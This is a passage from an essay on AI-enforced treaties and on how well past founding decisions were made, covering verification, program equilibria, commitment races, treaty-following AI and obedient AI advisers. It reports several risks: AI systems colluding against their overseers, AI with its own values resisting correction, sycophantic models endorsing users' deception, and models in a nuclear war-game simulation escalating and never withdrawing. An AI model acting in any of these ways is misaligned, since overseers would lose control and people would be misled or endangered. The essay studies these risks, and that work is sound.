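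The checks are there because an AI's goals may shift as it learns over decades of work. Random shifts are fairly easy to catch. If nine copies with different experience vote on each hard case, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting it wrong, the majority will be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. Voting would not catch a flaw in the original training because all nine copies would share it, and the original AI would approve of it. Somebody also has to explain the modern world to an AI that has spent two centuries in storage, and could slant the explanation.

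A single country could do this without a world government, and the result would matter for as long as that country kept a share of world power.

### What each side would need to see

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, but each would also need proof that all the other country's police and military AI followed the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, improves enough to reveal the AI's goals.

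Verifying AI systems is harder than verifying missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned only the SS-20. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, and experts from both countries could agree on what the measurements meant. Experts have no comparable instrument for AI, and interpretability does not yet provide evidence that all of them would accept as conclusive.

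*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centers as already deployable, so governments could start now. But the paper also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose top level, meant to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 ways to check that large AI projects follow agreed rules, and lists unsolved problems. Such checks can help show which model a data center ran and what data went into it, but as with secret loyalties, it is much harder to show how that model would behave just before a war.

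The treaty must also cover every machine. Suppose a country has a million military robots and has secretly altered 100 of them. If inspectors examined 1,000 at random, they would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding an altered one. To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to examine about 30,000. Automatically comparing the software on every declared robot would be quicker, but would miss undeclared robots. A government that opened its military AI to foreign experts might also be showing them how to defeat it.

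### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

Cooperation would be much easier if both sides could see each other's commitments clearly. Suppose countries A and B have each promised to stop secret weapons research. The table lists A's payoff first, using numbers that fit the description in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

| | B keeps the promise | B cheats |
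|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A gains 1 by cheating and B loses 2, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if neither cheated.

Now suppose each country hands the decision to a program that can read the other country's program before it acts. A's program keeps the promise if B's program is identical to it, and otherwise cheats. Both countries get 2 if B submits the same program, but B gets at most 1 if it submits any other. Neither country can gain by being the only one to switch programs, so cooperation is stable even though the payoffs have not changed.

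Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues (2010) extended it from computer programs to conditional commitments in general. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) suggest that documents such as company bylaws and national constitutions could act as the program.

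A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because one extra comment in the other program's code would make it cheat. Later versions check how the other program will behave instead. One of them cheats unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A theorem in logic shows that two copies of this program will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to need the other's proof first.

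*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another version, which has a small chance, say 5 percent, of cooperating without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation. This takes about 20 layers on average, and every layer above then copies that cooperation. A program that always cheats exploits this version 5 percent of the time.

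Real governments would see only part of each other's systems. Duclaux and colleagues modeled that case too, and found that more transparency made more cooperation possible. It also led to more cooperation in simulations where successful strategies spread. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that understand one another well might also collude against the people overseeing them. An AI inspector could collude in this way with the army it inspects.

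The theory also doesn't determine which agreement the two countries will reach. If both use programs that always cheat, neither can gain by switching, so that outcome is stable too. Some very uneven deals are also stable. A could install a program that cheats a third of the time as long as B always cooperates, and cheats every time if B doesn't. B gets 1.33 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts. A gets 2.33, and does better than B only because it committed first.

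### Racing to commit first

In a game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out the window wins if the other driver sees it in time.

Suppose two countries claim the same group of asteroids. If both compromise, each gets 2. If one insists and the other compromises, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both insist, they fight and get nothing. A country could win by giving the decision to an AI that will insist and that it cannot call back, unless its rival has already done the same.

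Let *p* be the chance that the rival has already committed. Committing is worth 3(1 − *p*), and being ready to compromise is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Committing is better whenever *p* is below one half. If each country puts the chance at 40 percent, both will commit and get nothing.

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes this danger for AI systems that choose actions only by their expected consequences. As a group, they would do better to learn more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. An obedient AI would not commit on its own initiative, but the government giving it orders would have the same incentives.

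One objection is that anyone clever enough to build such systems would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to move early works against the thinking that would reveal it. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI's code can be changed to bind it. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily could not make herself do it. He holds these views tentatively and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

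A natural defense is to build an AI that never gives in to unfair demands, but the two sides may disagree about what is fair. The United States might think an even split with China is fair, while China might prefer equal shares per person, which would give it about 80 percent. If each built an AI to fight for its own idea of a fair share, their claims would add up to 130 percent of the total.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, suggests making failed negotiations less destructive. Both sides would bargain as usual, but if talks failed, they would accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They would not have to agree on what was fair. If evenly matched sides could each expect 40 percent from a real war, as in the earlier example of humanity and an AI, each could expect 50 percent from a simulated war, because it would destroy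 nothing. But both sides might demand more if failure were less harmful, so each would want evidence that the other had not raised its demands. An AI already committed to fighting a real war could not accept a simulated one.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose a treaty bans weapons in orbit and lists the kinds its drafters knew about. Thirty years later, a company wants to launch a huge mirror that would send sunlight to a power station at night but could also set fire to a city. The treaty does not mention mirrors, so someone or something has to decide whether it allows them.

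An AI that followed the text literally would allow the mirror because it isn't on the list. Drafters could instead ban anything capable of destroying a city, but that would also rule out most large spacecraft, since a heavy object falling from orbit can do enormous damage.

People have already tried literal execution with money. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network, and under its terms the code overrode any description of it in words. The program paid out withdrawals before it updated the account balance, and in June 2016 someone used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly. They took about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. Although the code had run exactly as written, a month later most of the people running the network agreed to rewrite its records and return the money. A minority who objected kept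 the old records going as a separate currency.

In November 2017 a user, apparently by accident, disabled shared code that many digital wallets made by the company Parity depended on. This froze more than 500,000 units, then worth about $150 million. The network's users did not agree on a rescue that time, and the money stayed frozen.

These were simple programs that could not tell a theft from a withdrawal. A superintelligent enforcer would know what the drafters had meant, so these failures are mainly evidence against following the text without judgment. But the DAO's investors got their money back only because people could overrule the code. Designers of an AI-enforced treaty would try to make overruling the AI impossible, since a government that could do so could also break its promise.

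Asking the original AI would work better than reading the text literally. It could work out that the drafters wanted to prevent attacks from space, and allow the mirror only if it had a device that kept its beam away from cities. It would do worse if values had changed. If asked whether a treaty protecting "civilians" covered digital minds, it would either answer by the values of the year it was trained or guess at a view its makers never formed. The night-watchman essay suggests another instruction for unclear cases: do what a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength, would produce. That could keep up with changes in power, but it would give weak countries little protection.

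A human panel could learn from experience and explain its decisions to the people affected. But its members would have the final say over an AI army, so governments would have strong reasons to bribe or threaten them and would fight over every appointment. The panel could also reinterpret the treaty until few of its original commitments remained. The promise would then be no more reliable than the process for choosing the members.

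Legal scholars have begun to develop a fourth approach. Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) proposes AI agents that follow a state's instructions but refuse to do anything that would break a particular treaty. The idea adapts "law-following AI", a proposal for agents that obey domestic law, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues discuss in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). A treaty-following agent restrains only itself, so it is a more modest tool than an AI that polices a whole country, although a state that used such agents for everything would find the treaty hard to break.

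Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that even honest governments may need this. An AI that served only its government's interests might break a treaty without orders whenever that looked useful. Other countries could not tell whether someone had ordered the violation, and would probably assume someone had.

Faced with the mirror, a treaty-following agent would look up the relevant clause and apply the interpretation rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and take into account what the parties have since agreed and done. If the meaning was still unclear, it could consult records of the negotiations. It would then estimate the chance that launching the mirror was a breach, and refuse if that chance was above a limit set in the treaty. Because later practice counts, the treaty's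 meaning could change if both parties accepted the change. States could also write far longer treaties than human officials could use, with rules for individual military bases or for technologies that do not exist yet.

AI is already fairly good at legal argument. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. Judges gave them average to superior marks, including a few that were nearly perfect, though the legal analysis was weaker than the organization. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more serious problem. The models they tested could describe the correct way to establish a rule of customary international law, and gave plausible-looking answers. But when Deeks and Hollis asked how the models had reached those answers, they learned that the models had searched the general literature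 and relied on sources such as reports by nonprofits.

An agent might also favor readings that suit its own government, because developers often train models on human approval. States could flood the internet with their preferred interpretations so that future models learn them. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether an AI can really reflect on a treaty and decide to refuse, as the proposal assumes. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves consider today's agents too unreliable for the job.

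They suggest that the parties might not need to understand an agent's reasoning. The parties could instead test the agent on many cases until both were satisfied with its answers, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of past rulings. This would work well for foreseeable disputes but would give much less assurance about something like the mirror, which nobody would have thought to test.

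### Would states want to be bound?

One reader of the night-watchman essay doubts that treaties need a superintelligence to enforce them. The same reader suggests that states rarely bind themselves firmly because they don't know what they want to commit to. If so, better enforcement would change little.

Two arms control treaties give this some support, because the governments that negotiated them chose to include a way out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

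A country may want a way out of a treaty because it fears that the other side will cheat or that its own needs will change. Reliable enforcement would deal with cheating, so some countries would probably accept stronger promises than they do today. It would not help a government predict its own needs, which will be especially hard when technology is changing so much else. States might therefore bind themselves firmly on matters they understand, such as not invading each other, and avoid firm commitments on the rest. MacAskill notes that an AI-enforced treaty can prevent a destructive war without lasting forever, and a reauthorization clause would make it expire unless the parties renewed it.

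The reader's point is less reassuring about people who feel sure of what they want. A government with doubts will hesitate to bind its successors, but a dictator with a fixed ideology may bind his at once. Fear could also push cautious governments into permanent promises. A country about to fall far behind has good reason to demand a guarantee that can never lapse. It will do so early, while it can still threaten to fight and before anyone knows what they will lose by keeping the guarantee.

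## How well were past founding decisions made?

Long before AI, governments made hurried decisions that bound their successors. How well they decided is a separate question from how things turned out, because chance also affects outcomes. Betting your savings on one horse is a bad decision even if the horse wins, and a careful surgeon sometimes loses a patient.

We can judge a founding decision apart from its result by asking what the founders could know, how long they had, who was present, whether they considered alternatives, and whether they left a way to correct mistakes. The political theorist Jon Elster gives a reason for judging founders this way in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*. He argues that nobody has an independent standard for a good constitution, so a designer can at best reduce the distortions in how founders decide and accept whatever they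 produce. He calls this "impure procedural justice" because some distortions always remain.

People mostly remember the foundings that survived. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) counts 37 national constitutions written between 1789 and 1814, of which only the American and Norwegian ones are still in force. France was on its seventh by the end of 1814. Anyone who studied only the two survivors might credit the founders for results that were due to luck or geography. The five cases below therefore include one plan that failed outright and one peace that collapsed within twenty years.

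| Case | When | Who decided | Who had little or no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | May 25 to September 17, 1787 | 55 delegates from 12 states | Enslaved people, women, Native nations |
| Paris peace | January 18 to June 28, 1919 | Mainly the leaders of the US, Britain, France and Italy | Germany, Russia, most colonized peoples |
| Bretton Woods and San Francisco | July 1944; April to June 1945 | 44 and 50 countries, on terms that a few great powers had drafted | The defeated states and most colonized peoples |
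| Baruch Plan | June to December 1946 | A UN commission of 12 countries | Everyone else |
| Russian vouchers | 1992 to 1994 | A small government team and the parliament | Most of the people who received vouchers |

### Philadelphia, 1787

The delegates in Philadelphia knew a great deal for their time. The states had been trying out constitutions since 1776, and James Madison had studied how older confederations failed. The delegates compared rival plans and voted repeatedly on how to choose a president. They also ignored their instructions, since Congress had asked only for changes to the Articles of Confederation, as Elster (1995) recounts in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*. The delegates wrote a new constitution and decided that approval by nine states would be enough, although the Articles required all thirteen.

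The delegates to the US Constitutional Convention met in secret, which let them change their minds more freely but also made hard bargaining easier. Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large ones broke up the confederation. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied that the country had to be united, and that "if persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." The small states won equal votes in the Senate, one of the rules that owed most to threats. It is also one of the hardest to change, because under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote without its consent.

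The delegates made their worst decisions about slavery. Nearly 700,000 people, about 18 percent of the population, were enslaved. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union that could stop the slave trade at once. The convention agreed that Congress could not ban the trade before 1808 and that enslaved people who escaped to another state had to be returned. It also counted three-fifths of enslaved people when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives. A state with 100,000 free and 100,000 enslaved people counted as 160,000, so its free population had 60 percent more representation than 100,000 people in a state without slavery. In return, the trading states got a Congress that could regulate commerce by a simple majority.

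The delegates knew the objections to the slave trade. Madison objected that twenty more years of importing slaves would do all the harm that anyone could fear from the trade, and George Mason, a slaveholder, warned that slavery would bring the judgment of heaven on the country. Defenders of the compromise say that there would have been no union without it. That may be true of South Carolina, but Georgia had another reason to join, because it feared a war with the Creek nation and wanted federal protection. Its convention soon ratified the Constitution unanimously. The other delegates never found out how much less the two states would have accepted. Amendments needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the slave states could block any amendment ending slavery. Slavery ended only through a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

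*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* cites the deals made at the 1787 Constitutional Convention, including the one on the slave trade, as a reason to expect that the great powers could agree on the duties of a peacekeeping AI. The deals are good evidence that rivals can agree when they all want a union. But the delegates reached agreement partly at the expense of people who were not there, which should worry anyone in Taiwan's position.

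### Paris, 1919

The leaders who met in Paris had expert advice from more than fifty committees but failed to fit the committees' work together. Many committee members proposed harsh terms because they expected Germany to bargain them down, but the Allies never held those negotiations. Hardly anyone had read the whole treaty when the Allies handed it to the German delegation on May 7. Germany could reply only in writing, while the Allied naval blockade continued, and signed on June 28 under threat of invasion.

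Voters added to the pressure. The British government had just won an election in which its supporters promised to make Germany pay, and any sum the public would accept was higher than many experts thought Germany could pay. The leaders left the figure to a commission, which in 1921 set it at 132 billion gold marks, or about $33 billion. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had resigned from the British delegation in protest, thought Germany could pay $10 billion at most. Historians have since argued that the Allies seriously expected only about 50 billion marks, which is much closer to his limit, and some think Germany could have paid more than he believed. The size of the bill is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment. The leaders are easier to fault for imposing a treaty they had neither read as a whole nor discussed with Germany.

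The Treaty of Versailles provided for corrections, but the most important provision barely worked. It let the League of Nations advise its members to reconsider treaties that no longer fit the circumstances. This generally required unanimity, and no government ever changed a border that way. Reparations were easier to revise. Governments eased them in 1924 and 1929 and practically canceled them in 1932, the year before Hitler took power.

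### Bretton Woods and San Francisco, 1944 and 1945

The founders of the postwar institutions did much of their work before their conferences opened. Keynes, now advising the British Treasury, and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury began drafting rival monetary plans early in the war, and their governments published both in 1943. Delegates at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, then needed only three weeks to agree on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

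The British and American plans for Bretton Woods offered a real choice. Keynes wanted to charge countries that ran large trade surpluses as well as those that ran deficits, so that debtors would not have to make all the adjustments. The United States expected to be the main creditor and refused. The conference also ended in a rush, and Keynes later admitted that the delegates had signed before they could read a clean copy of the agreement. But the delegates had allowed for error. A country could change its exchange rate if its economy was badly out of balance, and members could amend the rules, as they did in the 1970s after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold.

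The great powers drafted most of the United Nations Charter in talks at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 and Yalta in February 1945. When 50 countries met in San Francisco that April, Australia led an attempt to limit the veto of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The great powers answered that without the veto there would be no charter. Australia's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The veto also applies to changes in the Charter, so each permanent member can block any amendment that would take its veto away.

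The United States tested the first atomic bomb twenty days after the UN Charter was signed. Most of the delegates who had written the Charter's rules on war and peace did not know that such a weapon was close, and more careful debate could not have made up for that.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The next spring, five consultants to the American government, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, spent about two months working out how the world might control atomic energy. They rejected a ban backed only by inspections, because a country could quickly turn civilian plants to making bombs. Instead, they proposed an international agency that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants.

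Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Under his proposal of June 14, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries destroying their bombs first and agreeing on controls afterwards. Either order left one side exposed while it waited for the other to keep its word. On July 1, with the talks under way, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. Ten of the commission's twelve members approved the plan at the end of December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

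American leaders disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, spoke of up to twenty years, while many scientists expected about five. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, little more than three years after Baruch's speech. Groves's error may have mattered, because a government that expects to lead for twenty years has little reason to make concessions. But the failure of the talks doesn't prove that anyone negotiated badly, since a more generous offer could also have failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, and he had reason to distrust an agency in which America's allies could outvote him.

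### Russian vouchers, 1992 to 1994

Of the five cases, Russian privatization most resembles dividing new resources among a whole population. Anatoly Chubais took charge of it in November 1991, and his small team, with Western advisers, got a program through parliament by the following June. The team hurried because factory managers were already taking state property for themselves and because it feared that the Communists would return. Chubais later said that each sale was a nail in the coffin of communism. Permanence was much of his aim, while other founders accepted it as a side effect or as a concession needed to reach agreement.

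From October 1992, each of Russia's roughly 148 million people, including children, could collect a voucher to exchange for shares. An earlier law had called for accounts in each person's name. The reformers instead chose vouchers that anyone could buy and sell, partly because vouchers were quicker to issue. To win over parliament, the reformers also let managers and workers buy a majority of their own company's shares on easy terms. Few Russians had ever owned a share, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, so many sold their vouchers for a little cash. At $10 each, a typical street price, all the vouchers were worth about $1.5 billion.

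Defenders of the program argue that managers would have stolen everything while the country waited for better laws, and that vouchers at least gave other people a share. The most notorious deals came after the vouchers, though critics often blame the vouchers for the oligarchs. In 1995 the government pledged shares in major oil and metals companies to banks in return for loans, ahead of an election it feared losing. The voucher program still fails the last test badly, because it had no procedure for reviewing who ended up with what. When the state took the main assets of the oil company Yukos in 2004, it used tax claims and had already jailed the main owner.

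### Founders in a crisis

All five groups worked during or just after an upheaval, and Elster's 1995 essay explains why this is normal. He lists eight circumstances that lead countries to write constitutions, including revolution, defeat in war and the collapse of a regime. Sweden's 1974 constitution is one of the few exceptions he gives to this pattern. He also distinguishes three motives among founders. Reason is an impartial concern for the public good or for people's rights, interest is concern for what benefits the founders or their group, and passion covers both sudden emotions and lasting hatreds.

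Elster finds two paradoxes. The first is that founders write for the distant future and so should work in calm conditions, but countries usually call for a new constitution in turbulent times, which favor passion and bargaining by threats. The second is that if founders wait for calm, they may not agree on anything, because nobody feels a need to give way. Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 both tried to reform their constitutions without a crisis and made no progress. Elster's examples come only from Europe and North America. In his later chapter, he softened the view that reason alone should rule, since passion can sometimes help and it may be fair to argue from self-interest if everyone else can do the same.

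Founders' interests also affect the rules they write about themselves. Elster notes that the parliaments that wrote the Polish constitution of 1921 and the French one of 1946 tried to strengthen parliament and weaken the executive. The great powers did much the same when they gave themselves a veto in the UN Security Council. Elster recommends having a special assembly write the constitution and not govern under it, mixing closed committees with open debates, and meeting far from troops and crowds. Too much openness can intimidate deputies. In the French Assembly of 1789, radicals circulated lists of the deputies who voted against them, and many deputies voted against their convictions out of fear.

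### What larger samples show

*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), examined 792 constitutions since 1789 and found an average lifespan of 17 years, ranging from about 10 in Africa to 32 in Western Europe. Wars and coups end many constitutions, but design matters too. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that was hard to amend. Constitutions approved by the public, through a referendum or an elected convention, also tended to last longer in democracies, though not in autocracies.

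None of this measures how well the founders decided. In Elkins and colleagues' theory, ambitious leaders are the main threat to a constitution, and an easily amended constitution survives partly because they can change it instead of scrapping it. Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their constitutions in the 1990s and 2000s by loosening presidential term limits. The US Constitution has lasted longest even though, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), it scores badly on all three features the researchers link to longevity. A small group that ignored its mandate wrote it, it contains little detail, and it is extremely hard to change.

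Norway is a better example of founders who allowed for their own mistakes. In 1814, 112 delegates, including 37 peasants, wrote its constitution in about five weeks while Sweden prepared to take over the country. The constitution barred Jews from entering Norway, a grave wrong that parliament removed by amendment in 1851. This required a two-thirds vote after an election, which is much easier than getting three-quarters of the American states to ratify an amendment. But the comparison with slavery is not quite fair, because no powerful group in Norway had built its wealth on keeping Jews out.

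A more direct measure of a constitution's quality is whether the country became more democratic after adopting it. *When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) covers 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. Democracy improved more where citizens had taken part in the process, and taking part in the drafting mattered much more than voting on the result. By one index, democracy rose after 73 of the new constitutions, but by another it rose after only 51.

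Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) disagree with an earlier study about who needs to take part in writing a constitution. In *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, they find that democracy improved when political parties with different supporters had to agree on the text, and that direct participation by citizens did not explain the improvement. In a 2018 draft, they object that the earlier study counted freely elected drafters as popular participation, although such drafters are usually party politicians. They compare the ten years before each constitution with the ten years after, which helps separate its effect from lasting differences between countries. The benefit comes mostly in the early years, while the parties that made the deal are still strong enough to defend it.

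Public consultation may also change less than it seems to. Hudson's *The impact of public participation in constitution making* compares three large efforts to gather citizens' views. Consultation had almost no effect on the text in South Africa, where parties were strong, and scattered effects in Brazil. It had large effects in Iceland, where the drafters did not belong to parties, but Iceland never adopted that draft. Hudson adds that consultation can make people support a constitution even if the drafters ignored everything they said, because most participants cannot tell whether anyone listened. Founders who wanted approval without giving up control could exploit this.

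### What the cases can support

Five famous cases show that well-informed founders can knowingly accept a terrible wrong to people who are absent, that governments can prepare carefully in the middle of a war, and that reformers can make a choice permanent on purpose. The cases differ too much to show how often founders fail or to prove that more time would have led to better decisions. The larger studies cover only constitutions, which may be a poor guide to treaties or the sale of property.

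Better analysis would have helped some of these founders more than others. An AI adviser could have read the whole Treaty of Versailles in a minute and pointed out the combined effect of its terms. It might also have corrected Groves's estimate. But it could have told the delegates in Philadelphia little about slavery that Mason had not already said. People also warned about the treaty and the veto at the time. These cases may be unrepresentative, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, but they suggest that ignorance was often not the main problem.

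Founders after transformative AI might also lack the experience of seeing an earlier arrangement fail, which helped the founders of 1787, 1944 and 1945. Those groups were replacing the Articles of Confederation, the monetary system between the wars and the League of Nations, respectively. Nobody has yet tried and failed to govern superintelligence or divide up galaxies. Future founders may also have less time. If events moved ten times faster, the sixteen weeks in Philadelphia would correspond to about eleven days. AI could write drafts in that time, but delegates would still have to bargain and persuade people at home.

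The biggest difference between past founding decisions and ones enforced by AI is that people could stop carrying out the past ones. Many bad decisions did less harm than they might have for this reason. Northern juries refused to convict people who helped others escape from slavery, and some states passed laws to obstruct slave catchers. The Allies gave up on collecting reparations after the First World War. Countries have usually replaced constitutions that were too rigid. An AI built to enforce the US Constitution as written in 1787 would have returned everyone who escaped from slavery, and AI enforcement could have kept a nearly unamendable constitution in force for as long as the machines kept running.

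## Would people served by obedient AI make these choices well?

Obedient AI would give future founders far more help than the delegates in Philadelphia or the leaders in Paris had. How much that would improve their choices depends on whether founders choose badly mainly because of what they don't know or because of what they want.

### What principals could ask for

An AI with no view of its own about who should own a galaxy could still help a president decide whether to sign a treaty that gives her country a fifth of the reachable galaxies forever. She could ask it what is most likely to go wrong in the first fifty years, and for the best case against signing, first as a Chinese diplomat would put it and then as a digital mind might. If the talks were stuck, the AI could draft hundreds of compromises and pick out the few that both delegations might accept. It could also tell her which clause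 she would probably regret, based on decisions she has regretted before. If she changed her mind before signing, it would help her change course.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much. Officials may distrust AI, procurement rules may keep the best models out of government, and leaders may never find the time to get used to them. He suggests that an independent agency could rate models on how well they help people form true beliefs and make good decisions.

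An AI with values of its own might be a worse adviser, because its values could be wrong and it might resist correction. MacAskill wants AI to have good values, but he notes that holders of a somewhat mistaken moral view will probably try to preserve it. An obedient AI can at least take new instructions when a wiser principal replaces a foolish one. If one company chose the values, it would put the same mistake into every copy of its AI, whereas human principals make different mistakes and can point out each other's.

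Giving AI values might also achieve little. MacAskill and Davidson think an AI's character matters a great deal, but they take seriously the objection that people's instructions will matter more. Someone determined to seize power will ignore an AI's objections or order it to behave differently. If the AI refuses, they can split the job into harmless-looking parts or retrain it. Even in a company where AI did all the other work, people would probably still decide how much computing power to use for safety research.

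### Better means, the same ends

Obedient AI makes the people it serves better at getting what they want, whatever that is. In 1787, an obedient AI could have told South Carolina's delegates how much the northern states would concede on slavery, and could have drafted stronger protections for slavery. George Mason would have had an AI too, and it might have improved his speeches against the slave trade, but enslaved people would have had no AI and no vote.

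A principal may also never ask an important question. The president with the treaty might ask which division of the galaxies the Senate will ratify without asking whether the beings who will live there should have a share. An obedient AI could raise that question unprompted if its developers had trained it to do so and it recognized that the question was important.

Today's models are weaker at choosing questions than at answering them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research ideas in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This is a high standard, and many heads of government would also fall short of it. Still, a president who relied on her AI to notice what she had overlooked would be relying on one of its weaker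 skills.

The people who reach power may not be the best ones to hold it. MacAskill hopes for leaders who are humble, cooperative and emotionally stable, and who act for the whole of society. Elections and boardroom contests also reward confidence and a strong desire to win. In 2015 the psychologist Emily Grijalva and her colleagues combined many studies of narcissism and leadership and found that narcissists were more likely than others to become leaders but were, on average, no more effective in the job. Most of those studies covered students and managers, so they are only indirect evidence about presidents.

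People often do not know exactly what they want, which gives an AI adviser more influence than the word "obedient" suggests. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of someone who asks an AI how to vote and has only weak views, even about how to think the question through. Many different answers would satisfy this person, so the AI has to choose one, and its choice helps form the wishes it will later carry out.

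Leaders in a crisis can be in the same position. Gorbachev repeatedly refused to hold the Soviet Union together by force, although hardliners pressed him to. MacAskill and Davidson ask what might have happened if an AI had been his closest confidant, writing his briefings and helping him reason. MacAskill compares choosing between kinds of AI adviser to choosing between presidents, and says most people would prefer a president whose advisers had moral character to one surrounded by "cronies and yes-men".

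Comparing obedient AI to a yes-man, who says what pleases his boss, is a little unfair. An obedient AI tries to do what its principal wants, so a principal who wants the truth can order it to be blunt. But people may not give that order, or may not like the result.

### What flattery does to judgment

In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, published experiments on the use of AI for personal advice. They first compared answers from 11 leading models with answers from people. The models' answers endorsed what the user had done 50 percent more often, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

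Cheng and her colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to an AI about a real conflict in their own lives. Those who got a flattering model ended up more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted that model more, and were more willing to use it again.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar in politics the same month, in three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they thought the one that disagreed with them was highly biased. The agreeable chatbot changed opinions mainly by presenting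 facts that favored one side.

The last two findings are the most worrying for early decisions. A president who told her AI to be blunt might still see its objections as bias and have her staff "fix" it. An AI that told her only the true facts that favored her plan would seem honest.

These were short conversations with ordinary people, mostly about quarrels and familiar political issues. A president also hears from a cabinet, an opposition and a hostile press. The models date from 2025, and developers can reduce flattery through training once they can measure it. Customers do complain about some failures of judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that feedback on a new OpenAI model was mostly negative because the model struggled to work out what the user wanted, even though it solved extremely hard problems. Flattery is harder for customers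 to correct because they enjoy it. MacAskill and Davidson list it among the traits that competition may push companies to build.

### Mediators and war games

The best-known test of AI as a mediator is a Google DeepMind experiment that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2024. Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on divisive questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. An AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticized the draft, and the AI revised it. The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

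That is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The groups were also discussing public policy, so no member stood to lose military power or claims in space by agreeing. The method should help most when people disagree partly because they misunderstand one another. It cannot do much for anyone outside the group, such as Taiwan in a bargain between Washington and Beijing. It also needs an AI that works for both sides, and two obedient AIs that each tried to get the most for their own government would not fill that role.

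Models have done much worse as commanders. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a simulation in which three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, however badly it was doing, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance.

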